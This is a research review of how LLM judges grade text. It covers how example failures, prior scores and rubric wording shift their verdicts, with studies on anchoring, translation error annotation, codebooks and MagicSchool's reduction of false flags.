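Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a single example failure, but it can't show whether the example made the judge stricter. If a low example made the judge take one point off all four responses, the same response would still win. Accuracy could also rise just because the scores spread out and produced fewer ties. When the judge had no example and made one call, 20.4% of the questions ended in a tie, which counted as wrong. GPT-5.4 itself supplied the examples' scores, so a "low" example may have had a fairly high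 score.

### Examples with and without a rubric

In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) compared a rubric with graded examples, using written answers from a university bioinformatics course. Teaching assistants had marked 670 answers to 36 questions by deciding whether each answer met the question's criteria. Six language models then graded the same answers using the rubric, up to ten graded examples, or both.

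With only the rubric, the models were stricter than the assistants, crediting fewer criteria. They were more lenient with only the examples, and in between with both. The three versions were about equally accurate, which is possible because accuracy counts wrongly withheld credit and wrongly given credit the same way. For example, a judge that wrongly withholds credit ten times and wrongly gives it twice in 100 decisions is 88% accurate, and so is a judge that does the reverse, but students would get noticeably different marks from the two.

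It is unclear why examples made the models lenient. One possible reason is that a graded answer shows how loosely an assistant read the rubric's requirements, which the rubric alone doesn't show. The researchers chose examples that covered different combinations of met and unmet criteria, so a prompt with only failures might have had a different effect. Examples alone worked much worse on hard and open-ended questions. Poličar and colleagues suggest that answers to these questions vary too much for a few examples to cover.

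How similar the examples are to the answer being graded seems to matter in general. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025) had models grade short answers from three datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the models no examples, five random examples, or the five examples most similar to the answer being graded. All the examples were graded answers to the same question. These are the results for GPT-4o. A correlation of 1 means its grades rise and fall exactly in line with the instructors' grades, and the typical error (root mean squared error) gives extra weight to large mistakes.

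| Dataset | Measure | No examples | Random | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Correlation | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Texas | Typical error | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| SAF | Correlation | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| SAF | Typical error | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| SciEntsBank | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| SciEntsBank | Typical error | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |

These gains are much larger than the one or two points in the GPT-5.4 experiment. One reason may be that the prompts here contained neither a rubric nor a model answer, so the examples were the judge's only information about the instructors' standards. In a separate test on mathematical proofs, the researchers always supplied similar examples and added a rubric. The grades became significantly more accurate for two of the four questions.

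A model could also do well here by giving each answer roughly the same grade as the example it most resembles. This works when similar answers deserve similar grades, but fails when the resemblance is superficial, as it is between the bridge example and the correct library summary, which has "March" instead of "12 March".

### Earlier scores for the same response

The clearest evidence that a number can anchor an LLM judge comes from previous scores rather than examples. In some systems, a model revises its work until a judge accepts it, and the judge's prompt may still include the previous score when it grades the next version. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how that score affects the judge.

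Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of moderate to good quality, and they were the same in every condition. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, text and rubric. In a second, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In a third, the prompt also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4 without telling the judge.

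This table compares the version with a prior score to the version with no history at all.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
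| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the rubric included an example, though for two of them the drop was very small. The two most affected judges were large commercial models and the least affected was a small open one, so larger models were not reliably less affected. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for the other texts. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may react differently.

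In at least one case, the size of the prior score had little effect. GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score. Whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, the probability of a "5" fell from 93% to almost nothing and the probability of a "4" rose to almost 100%. On a summary, though, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. The attempt number appeared along with the prior score, so the experiment can't isolate the prior score's effect.

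Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect on labels, using 441 items from a system that checks marketing messages for compliance. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it relabelled them without being shown an earlier label, and 11.3% when it was shown the earlier wrong label. The older model had labelled the other 219 items correctly. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for these as if it were the earlier one, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

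Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history removed the average loss of accuracy on those 219 items, but the score for a summary still fell by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63.

### Why a number and an example failure are different anchors

A prior score rates the response under review, so a judge that hasn't been told the score is random has some reason to take it into account. An example failure doesn't rate that response, so the judge doesn't have the same reason to consider it.

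A number in the prompt is also already in the form of the answer, since the judge has to write a number from 0 to 5. But to apply the bridge example, the judge has to decide what went wrong in it and whether the same thing happened in the new summary. An example failure can therefore mislead a judge in ways that a number cannot, such as by suggesting that only dates matter. Whether judges also carry over an example's specific errors is a separate question.

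The two kinds of anchoring should produce different patterns in the grades. A number is unrelated to whether a summary contains dates, so any shift it causes should be fairly general, although scores near a boundary will change more easily. The content of the bridge example should mainly affect summaries that resemble it. If the editor's judge became stricter about dates but not about invented causes, the example's content would be the more likely reason.

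A scored example failure, such as the bridge summary with a 2 beside it, gives the judge both a type of mistake and a low number. Leaving out the 2 would remove the numerical anchor, but the judge would then have to determine how many points to deduct for a wrong date.

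## Does an LLM judge copy the errors it is shown?

A judge could copy an example failure literally, by flagging the same words wherever they recur. After seeing the bridge example, it might flag "14 May" in a summary of an article where that date is correct. This copying is easiest to see in machine translation, because graders there mark the exact words that are wrong. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested it in the most detail. The study is close to the question about rubrics but doesn't answer it directly, because the judge's examples were translations of the same sentence it had to grade.

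### A judge that sees other translations of the same sentence

The graders in this study followed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking translation errors. A professional annotator highlights each error and assigns it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity of minor, major or critical. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of MQM, found that crowdworkers' ratings correlated poorly with those of professional translators. Professionals don't always agree with each other either. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives their pairwise agreement as about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, where 1 is perfect agreement.

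Finkelstein and colleagues used data from translation competitions, in which annotators had marked the errors in a dozen or more systems' translations of the same sentences. To have Gemini 1.5 Pro judge one system's translation, the researchers showed it the other systems' translations of that sentence with the annotator's marks. For English to German, the judge received 11 examples containing about 35 errors in total. The same annotator's marks on the translation under review served as the reference labels. The researchers call this method Specialist AutoMQM.

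They scored the judge with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A judge that flags every word has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is poor. In this study, precision and recall are measured in characters. If an annotator marks "14 May", which is six characters with the space, and the judge flags only "14", its precision is 100%, its recall is 33% and its F1 is 50%. A character flagged with the wrong severity earns half credit.

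### The Parrot baseline

To find out how far literal copying would get the judge, Finkelstein and colleagues built a "Parrot". This is a simple rule with no language model behind it. It takes every error marked in the examples, checks whether the same text occurs in the new translation, and flags it if so. They also ran the judge with shuffled examples, which came from many different sentences. These are the results for English to German:

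| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 25.6 | 29.9 | 27.6 |
| Judge with shuffled examples | 27.9 | 35.1 | 31.1 |
| Judge with examples of the same sentence | 45.0 | 46.4 | 45.7 |

For Chinese to English, the F1 scores were 36.5, 37.6 and 57.5. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did much better with examples of the same sentence than with shuffled ones.

The judge's recall was higher than the Parrot's because it found errors whose wording did not appear in the examples. In one case, earlier translations from Chinese had the speaker deleting "all the music" or "all the fun" from their favourites, and the judge flagged "all the games" in the new one. Its precision was higher because it left alone some text that was wrong in an example but right in the new translation. For instance, one Chinese sentence contrasts two words for a customer. Using "customer" for both was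 wrong, but "customer" was fine in a translation that used "client" for the other word.

The gap between the Parrot and the judge rules out literal copying as the full explanation, but the judge may still have noticed which part of a sentence the other systems got wrong and looked for errors in the same place, as the example about the games suggests. This strategy is sensible when every example translates the same sentence, but it would be less so for the editor's judge, because a wrong date in an article about a bridge doesn't help locate the errors in a summary about a library.

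A further test gives better evidence of copying. The researchers removed from the examples every error that the annotator had also marked in the new translation, so the judge couldn't score by repeating them. For English to German, F1 fell from 45.7 to 38.3, still higher than with shuffled examples. But 27.5% of the errors that the judge flagged exactly matched an error in the examples, and 65% matched when longer and shorter versions of the same text were included. Since the filter had removed the copies that would have been right, an exact match could at best overlap with a real error. The judge did copy, sometimes wrongly, though the filter makes its copying look less accurate than it would be in normal use. Finkelstein and colleagues emphasise the looser matches, which they take as a sign that the judge responds to the meaning of an error and can recognise it in altered wording.

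### More examples, fewer repeated errors

The judge became more selective as it was given more examples, whereas a judge that mainly copied should have flagged more errors. F1 rose until the judge had seven examples for English to German and 12 for Chinese to English. The later gains came from precision, while recall levelled off or began to fall.

Finkelstein and colleagues also compared the errors the judge flagged when shown three examples with those it flagged when shown 11. It flagged about 14,500 errors in each case. They set aside the errors flagged in both cases and checked how many of the rest exactly matched an error in the full set of 11 examples. There were 4,142 matches with three examples but only 2,327 with 11, even though the judge had seen more of the example errors in the second case.

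Their explanation is that examples show the judge what to leave alone as well as what to flag, because they also contain text that the annotator did not mark. Suppose a phrase is wrong in one translation but correct in three others. A judge shown only the first might flag the phrase everywhere, while a judge shown all four has evidence that whether the phrase is wrong depends on the context.

However, a matching error in these counts may not have been copied. The version with three examples had not seen the other eight, so it must have found some of the matching errors by itself. In a second comparison, the judge with shuffled examples had seen hardly any of the errors in question, yet it flagged 6,374 matching errors that the full method did not. The full method flagged only 494 that the shuffled version did not. The counts are therefore better evidence that examples can stop a judge from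 flagging errors than of how often it copies them.

A single example failure gives the judge much less information. The bridge example shows only one date, which is wrong, so the judge can't tell from it when a date is acceptable.

### Imitating a particular annotator

The judge also picked up the habits of the person who had marked the examples. The researchers had further rounds of marks, in which different annotators had reviewed the same translations. They took the examples from these later rounds and kept the first-round marks as the reference labels. The results for English to German were:

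| Source of the marks in the examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator as the reference labels | 45.0 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| A different annotator | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| Two different annotators, with their marks merged | 26.7 | 36.6 | 30.8 |

When the marks came from a different annotator, seeing the same sentence no longer helped, and the judge did about as well as with shuffled examples. Second-round annotators had an F1 of 34.9 against the first round. The judge could therefore match an annotator better than another professional did, but only if it had seen that annotator's marks. Part of its high score must come from copying the annotator's personal habits, such as how readily they mark an awkward phrase.

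*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that predicts how individual people will label a text. It similarly found that a person's own labelled examples were crucial to the system's performance.

When two annotators' marks were merged, each example showed the judge more errors. The judge then found more of the reference errors, but it also flagged more errors that weren't in the reference labels. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that many of these were real errors that the first-round annotators had missed. That is plausible, but the judge may also have become too ready to flag errors, and the reference labels can't be used to tell which explanation is right if they are incomplete. Either explanation implies that including an example with many marks in a rubric makes a judge stricter.

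### Examples from an unrelated sentence

Rubric examples rarely come from the text under review, so another of the study's comparisons is more relevant. The researchers gave the judge translations of a single unrelated sentence, marked by the annotator who had supplied the reference labels. For English to German, the judge did worse than with examples from many sentences. Averaged over ten runs, recall was 20.4 instead of 35.5, and precision was 26.1 instead of 28.3. For Chinese to English, recall also dropped, from 44.6 to 28.6, but precision rose slightly.

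Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the shuffled examples may have done better because they sometimes included the sentence under review. But the English to German test had 460 sentences, so if the shuffling was random, only about 2% of the translations would have had such an example among their 11.

A more likely reason is that translations of one sentence contain a narrow range of errors. If most of them mistranslate the same idiom, the judge sees many versions of one mistake and may become less likely to flag others, just as a grader might after treating the bridge example as the definition of an unsupported claim. The number of errors could also matter. If the unrelated sentence was easy to translate, the examples would contain few marked errors, and the judge might infer that errors are rare. The study did not separate these explanations.

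Examples of the same task don't always help, either. On MT-Bench, a set of difficult questions for chatbots, the researchers' method was not significantly better than shuffled examples. Different people had rated the answers to each question, so the judge had no single rater to imitate.

### Newer judges and more general examples

All the judges in Finkelstein and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 600 English-to-Russian translations, with examples more like those in a rubric. GPT-5.2 was the judge. One version of the instructions defined each error category in full, and another added short examples of errors to the definitions to clarify where each category begins and ends. The study's scores count whole errors instead of characters, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

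| Instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the task | 48.3 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Full definitions | 44.7 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| Full definitions with short examples | 53.8 | 30.9 | 39.3 |

The last two versions differ only in the examples, so comparing them is close to a direct test of example failures in an LLM judge's rubric. The examples raised both precision and recall, so they did more than make the judge flag more text. But these are overall scores, which could have risen even if the judge got better at the illustrated errors and worse at others.

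Popov and colleagues then added complete translations to the prompt, with all their errors marked. Average F1 fell from 39.3 without marked translations to 37.0 when the marks came from a public translation competition, but it improved when several experts had agreed on the marks. Two translations chosen to cover most error categories and severities raised recall from 30.9 to 39.8 and lowered precision from 53.8 to 51.1. With these in the prompt, the short examples in the definitions no longer made a difference.

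The marked translations also helped with other language pairs. Two English–Russian examples were as useful for judging translations into German as two English–German ones, and slightly more useful for Chinese to English. Since the wording of a Russian error can't recur in a German text, the judge must have learned something more general, such as how minor an error can be and still count.

*JuICE* (2026) provides better evidence on whether examples narrow what a judge looks for. It tests whether LLM judges notice cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice written for people in four countries. Some are surface errors, such as a grammatical mistake or a false statement about a custom. Others require more interpretation. For example, a story set in Indonesia might present jasmine as a pleasant city smell, when local readers associate it with funerals.

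The judge, Gemma 4 31B, had to find the errors with different kinds of help. One set of examples covered all seven error types, and another covered only the two types of surface error. Each set had 14 paragraphs with errors and two without.

| Added to the prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.8 | 34.0 |
| Examples of surface errors only | 58.0 | 33.9 |
| Examples of all seven types | 52.1 | 37.9 |
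| Definitions of all seven types | 54.9 | 36.7 |
| Definitions and examples of all seven types | 52.1 | 38.5 |

When the examples showed only surface errors, the judge's overall recall hardly changed, but its recall fell for four of the five error types that require interpretation. This is consistent with the examples narrowing the judge's search. However, this comparison used only one model, and the paper does not report that the drops were statistically significant. The examples were whole paragraphs with every error listed, which is more than most rubrics provide.

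Examples of all seven types helped the judge find more errors but also led to more false flags. Some of those flags may have been reasonable, because the reference labels include only errors that every human validator accepted.

### When examples and definitions conflict

Social scientists have studied a similar problem with codebooks, which are written instructions for sorting texts into categories. Codebooks resemble the editor's list of error labels, but their categories are usually events or policies. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) removed parts of a codebook on political violence in Pakistan to see how a small model, Mistral-7B, would respond. The entry for "riot" had a definition, clarifications of what it does and does not cover, a positive example (a clash between two student groups) and a negative example (a mob attacking the police, which belongs under "violent political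 demonstration"). In a rubric, an example failure corresponds to the positive example, and a passing example corresponds roughly to the negative one.

The model did best with the whole codebook, with an average F1 of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing parts generally lowered its score, so the examples and clarifications were probably useful. But it did better with only the category names than with both names and definitions, which suggests that it wasn't applying the definitions reliably. It also took shortcuts in another set of texts, such as labelling a report "rally" when that word appeared in the first sentence, though the codebook's definition pointed to "demonstration". A judge could similarly match the vocabulary of an example failure and ignore what made the example wrong.

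In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models classify political events. Average F1 across the categories rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with worked examples and rules for difficult cases. The examples and rules were introduced together, so the effect of the examples alone is unknown. Reversing the order of the entries in the longest version of the codebook, with the content unchanged, changed 21.2% of the answers.

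Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated the influence of examples from that of definitions. For each political text, they found the most similar texts that people had already labelled and put them in the prompt. They then compared the model with a rule, much like the Parrot, that assigns the most common label among those texts. On two of their three datasets, this rule achieved 74–93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from the examples. The model was most useful when the similar texts had different labels. Copying accounts for much more here than in the translation study. Similar texts usually belong in the same category, whereas an error in one translation often doesn't recur in the next.

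In the dataset on violence in Pakistan, the researchers also swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" on the examples but left the definitions unchanged, so the examples contradicted the definitions. Mistral-7B's F1 fell from 0.774 to 0.455, and that of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.806 to 0.430. Without the definitions, the scores were only slightly lower, at 0.407 and 0.402, so the definitions did little to offset the swapped labels.

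These prompts contained up to 20 examples chosen for their similarity to the text, so one generic example in a rubric should have less influence. Randomly chosen examples made the models less accurate than no examples. Still, the result is a reason to check the examples whenever a definition changes. If the editor decides to accept rounded figures but leaves one in the rubric as an example failure, the judge may keep flagging them.

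## Why is a named error type flagged too often?

When an example failure makes a grader look harder for an error, the grader can find more real cases but also flag more sound responses. This happened in the *JuICE* experiment, where examples of all seven error types raised the judge's recall and lowered its precision. How much the extra false flags matter depends on how rare the error is.

### How a rare error lowers precision

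Suppose the editor has 1,000 summaries, and 50 of them contain an unsupported claim. Without the bridge example, a grader catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950. With the example, the grader catches 90% and wrongly flags 8%. These rates are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Without the example | With the example |
|---|---|---|
| True flags (out of 50 faulty summaries) | 40 | 45 |
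| False flags (out of 950 sound summaries) | 19 | 76 |
| All flags | 59 | 121 |
| Precision | 68% | 37% |

The editor now has to read 62 more flags to find five more errors. The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With the example, this gives (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.08) = 0.045 / 0.121 ≈ 0.37.

The false-positive rate matters more than recall because it applies to the 950 summaries without the error, while recall applies only to the 50 with it. Each extra percentage point in the false-positive rate adds 9.5 false flags, while each extra point of recall adds 0.5 true flags.

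On a batch in which half the summaries were faulty, the same grader would make 450 true flags and 40 false ones, a precision of 92%. A test set with many failures can therefore hide the problem. Precision can also fall when the grader hasn't changed. If the program that writes the summaries improves until only 10 in 1,000 contain an unsupported claim, even the grader without the example drops to a precision of 29%, with 8 true flags and about 20 false ones.

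### What could raise the false-positive rate

One possible cause is the wording of the question. "Does the summary contain an unsupported claim?" names the error to look for, and a grader who has just read an example of that error may take the question as a hint that the summary contains it. None of the studies in this section compares such a question with a neutral one.

The closest evidence comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which asked 18 models whether an output met a criterion, using 2,458 pairs of outputs and criteria. The outputs were research reports and records of AI agents programming. The researchers read through the leading models' wrong verdicts and found that judges sometimes imposed requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as particular wording. On the programming records, GPT-5.4 often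 treated an optional condition as compulsory or applied a condition that had never taken effect. The study did not vary example failures, but it shows that a judge can find a violation by reading too much into a criterion.

A second possible cause is that judges react to a surface feature of the error, such as a date, even when the error is absent. Nearly every news summary contains a date, and most of the dates are right, so a judge that has learned from the bridge example to flag dates could flag many sound summaries.

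LLM judges sometimes give too much weight to details. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, using the same prompts. For Google's Gemini Flash models, they had another model classify the errors in cases that an older version had graded correctly and a newer one had not. When the grading prompt was simple, the classifying model attributed 31.3% of these errors to overemphasizing a single keyword, constraint or side topic, 13.9% to reading the criteria too strictly, and 6.4% to shallow word matching.

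When the judge instead worked through a rubric of questions about each passage, fixation on one detail accounted for only 1.1% of the new mistakes. In 33.3%, the judge dismissed a marginally relevant passage as completely irrelevant. These percentages cover only cases where a newer version did worse, and the researchers checked just 50 of the classifications by hand. The task also differed from finding errors, and the prompts did not vary any examples.

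### How people widen a category when its cases become rare

Human graders may also flag too much because their idea of the error changes as they work. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and said whether each dot was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for one group. By the last 200, this group was calling dots blue that it would probably have rejected at the start. The other group, for whom blue dots stayed equally common, did not change.

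The final data came from only 21 students, but the effect recurred in follow-up experiments. It persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid some of them for doing so. The effect was the same whether blue dots became rare suddenly or gradually. When blue dots became more common, people counted fewer shades as blue.

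Levari and colleagues found the same widening when people judged whether computer-generated faces looked threatening. In the experiment most like grading text, participants read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided which to allow. Once unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Similarly, if wrong dates become rare in the editor's summaries, a human rater may start to flag "March" where the article has "12 March". This could happen with or without the bridge example, so it is a separate explanation for over-detection. The example might even limit the widening by giving the rater a fixed case for comparison, but these experiments don't test that.

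Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people missed a higher proportion of targets when these were rare and became less willing to call an ambiguous item a target.

The direction of the effect seems to depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study of skin lesions that tested this. With feedback, people became more cautious when the lesions they were looking for were rare. Without feedback, they shifted slightly towards widening the category, but the shift was not statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes feedback as able to change the direction of the effect.

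Most graders receive no feedback on individual verdicts. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which examines how security professionals miss rare fake IDs, explains that there would be no need for a human screener if somebody already knew the right answer. Without feedback, human graders are more likely to widen a category than to narrow it, although the skin-lesion result suggests that the effect may be small. Training could change this. In the skin-lesion study, people who had experienced rare targets with feedback stayed more cautious in the next block of trials. A rater who trains with feedback on mostly sound summaries might later miss errors.

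It is not clear whether LLMs widen categories in this way. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, tested an LSTM, an older and far simpler kind of neural network than an LLM. They trained it to sort numbers as high or low, and made high numbers rare halfway through. On a test set where high numbers were still rare, the network correctly classified only 61% of them but nearly all the low ones. It was biased towards the common category, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found in people.

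This result is weak evidence about LLM judges, because they learned their categories from a vast amount of text before receiving the rubric. A judge that grades each summary in a separate call also can't detect that an error has become rare, though one that grades many summaries in one prompt could.

### False flags at MagicSchool

The most detailed account of over-detection by LLM judges comes from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company reduced false flags from its judges. The judges check the tools' responses after the fact, and analysts review the flags to decide whether a product needs to change. A separate system handles urgent safety problems.

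Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined the failures and confirmed 6% of them. One upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the judge's pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team spent time establishing that the products had not got worse.

The study covers 21 judges, each of which looked for one type of failure, such as bias or excessive praise, using a rubric with definitions and examples. To measure how often they raised a flag, the team used 2,482 responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written to invented prompts. The prompts were meant to be difficult, but most of the responses were supposed to be acceptable.

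With the original rubrics, the 21 judges raised 4,002 flags on these responses. The team's review found that only 24 were correct, making 99.4% of them false. Each judge flagged 7.7% of the responses on average, but 84% of the responses received a flag from at least one judge.

That average is close to the 8% false-positive rate in the editor's example, but precision was 0.6% instead of 37% because the base rate of failures was much lower. The 21 judges made about 52,000 verdicts in total, and the team confirmed failures in fewer than one in a thousand.

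The flags also came disproportionately from two judges, one for shallow responses and one for AI-style writing, which together produced about 61% of them. Both failures are matters of degree, so a judge checking for either one can usually find some of it.

| Failure | Judge after the changes | Responses flagged before | Responses flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks depth or reasoning | Sonnet 4.5, five runs | 54.71% | 0.12% |
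| AI-style writing | Sonnet 4.5, four runs | 43.71% | 0.04% |
| Weak or unsupported arguments | Sonnet 4.5, five runs | 15.27% | 0.04% |
| Language too advanced for the pupil | GPT-5.4, one run | 11.28% | 0.00% |
| Refusal of a legitimate request | Sonnet 4.5, five runs | 10.76% | 0.20% |
| Excessive praise | Sonnet 4.5, three runs | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| Mathematical errors | GPT-5.4, five runs | 0.32% | 0.40% |

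The rubric for excessive praise shows how a surface feature can replace a definition. It listed four triggers, any one of which meant a fail. One was praise so heavy that it crowded out the educational content, with a threshold of three praise phrases in a short span. The rubric also required the praise to be unambiguously excessive, but in practice the judge could count the phrases without assessing whether they were excessive. It flagged warm responses that contained specific corrections because they included enough encouraging phrases.

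In the new version, the judge may fail a response only if it fits one of the four original categories, the judge can quote the problem, the problem is obvious on a careful first reading, and flattery is the main substance of the response. The threshold for heavy praise rose to five phrases, and the count became only supporting evidence. If the judge has to go through the response sentence by sentence to find five, it must pass the response. This rubric is a good illustration, but it produced only about 8 of the 4,002 flags.

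The team made similar changes to other rubrics, using three standard edits. They told ten judges to pass a response if the violation was a matter of opinion. They told six that the failure had to dominate the response, so a single instance was not enough. For eleven, they simplified checklists in which any one item could cause a fail, so that the rubric asked whether the response as a whole showed the failure.

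They also ran most judges several times on each response and flagged a response to the analysts only if every run gave it a fail. Finally, they chose a model for each judge. All 21 had started with Sonnet 4.5, and nine moved to GPT-5.4 or Haiku 4.5.

To check that the judges had not become too lenient, the team assembled 570 responses with severe, obvious failures. They used a language model to generate most types of failure, but wrote responses by hand for the safety-critical types and wherever commercial models refused. The team rejected one proposed rubric for student safety because it passed a response that answered a distressed student's academic question and ignored the distress. Before the changes, individual judges caught between 73.3% and 100% of the failures they were tested on; afterward, the judges caught all 570.

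On the 2,482 benchmark responses, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. Besides the extensive softening, the team had made nine rubrics stricter about particular failures, which may explain the gain in correct flags.

### How much the MagicSchool result shows

The drop in flags is too large to be an accident. But Rohlfs and colleagues changed the rubrics, models and number of runs together, so they can't say how much each change contributed, and they did not test the examples in the rubrics separately. The study is evidence that rubric wording can contribute to over-detection, but only indirect evidence about example failures.

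Two results give clues about the effect of each change. Five judges still ran only once per response after the changes, so their improvement must have come from the rubric, the model or both. In an early test, the team kept three rubrics unchanged but went from one run per response to three, and flags fell by about 40%.

If a judge flagged 8% of sound summaries at random, three runs would all wrongly flag the same summary only 0.05% of the time (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08), a reduction of more than 99%. The actual reduction was only 40%, so the judges must have repeated many of the same flags in every run. That suggests a stable cause in the rubric or the model. Rohlfs and colleagues also conclude from their records that the rubric edits accounted for most of the improvement, although they did not measure this.

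Peng and colleagues saw something similar when they took a majority vote over repeated verdicts from one judge. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes, and further votes could not correct the judge's consistent mistakes. Requiring every run to return a fail also means missing more real errors. If the editor's grader catches 90% of unsupported claims and its misses are random, three runs will all catch the same claim only 73% of the time.

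The improvement may be smaller than measured for other reasons. The team chose the final settings using the same 2,482 responses on which it reported results, so the judges may do worse on new material. People checked all 88 of the later flags, but fixed rules dismissed some of the original 4,002 and may have thrown out correct ones. Part of the rise from 24 to 43 could come from this difference in review. The team also excluded five judges from the 21 because they checked long lists of instructions and it could not reduce their flags to an acceptable level. The best versions of these five still flagged between 2.23% and 20.72% of the responses.

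The severe failures are a weak test of recall because the team dropped every borderline case and kept only cases on which several LLM judges had agreed. Some judges were also tested on very few cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the new judges miss, and some of the edits make such misses likely. In the editor's rubric, a rule that the failure must dominate the response would be a mistake, because it would pass Summary B of the library article, which contains one invented cause among otherwise accurate statements.

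Rohlfs and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of the flags for incomplete responses. In the main text they call all 20 of the remaining flags false, but in an appendix table caption they call them confirmed true positives. The totals support the main text. The team confirmed 16 flags for malformed responses and 14 for responses that broke off, so another 20 would bring the total to 50, more than the 43 correct flags in the whole set.

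Those 30 flags also affect how to interpret the final precision. Malformed responses and responses that break off in the middle are fairly easy to verify. Excluding flags for these two types of failure, 13 of the remaining 58 were correct, or about 22%. Most flags for failures that require more interpretation were probably still false.

### Over-critical judges of translation

LLM judges can also flag more than people do because they have a lower threshold for what counts as an error. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) gave three models no examples and had them mark errors in Chinese-to-English translations that human experts had already marked.

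| Judge | Errors per passage, experts | Errors per passage, judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o | 1.59 | 3.29 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 1.57 | 2.58 |

The experts' numbers vary because each model returned usable answers for a different set of passages. All three models are old, and current ones may be less strict.

The researchers looked at a sample of the extra errors and found that they were generally real, and that many were subtle flaws the experts had let pass. For example, GPT-4o marked "The battery is working" as a major error because the Chinese sentence says that the battery is in use. The objection is fair but strict. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to find fault by asking them to identify up to five errors in each translation. Wang and colleagues did not test a prompt without that request.

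They then revised the prompt for GPT-4o to explain each type of error and include an example of an omission and one of a punctuation error. The judge now rated each error's severity from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between "major" and "minor", which let the researchers discard the mildest errors afterwards. The last column compares quality scores calculated from the judge's errors with scores calculated from the experts'.

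| GPT-4o's marks | Errors | Errors per passage | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3,146 | 3.3 | 0.485 |
| Revised prompt, all errors | 2,428 | 2.7 | 0.492 |
| Revised prompt, without severity 1 and 2 | 1,307 | 1.4 | 0.504 |

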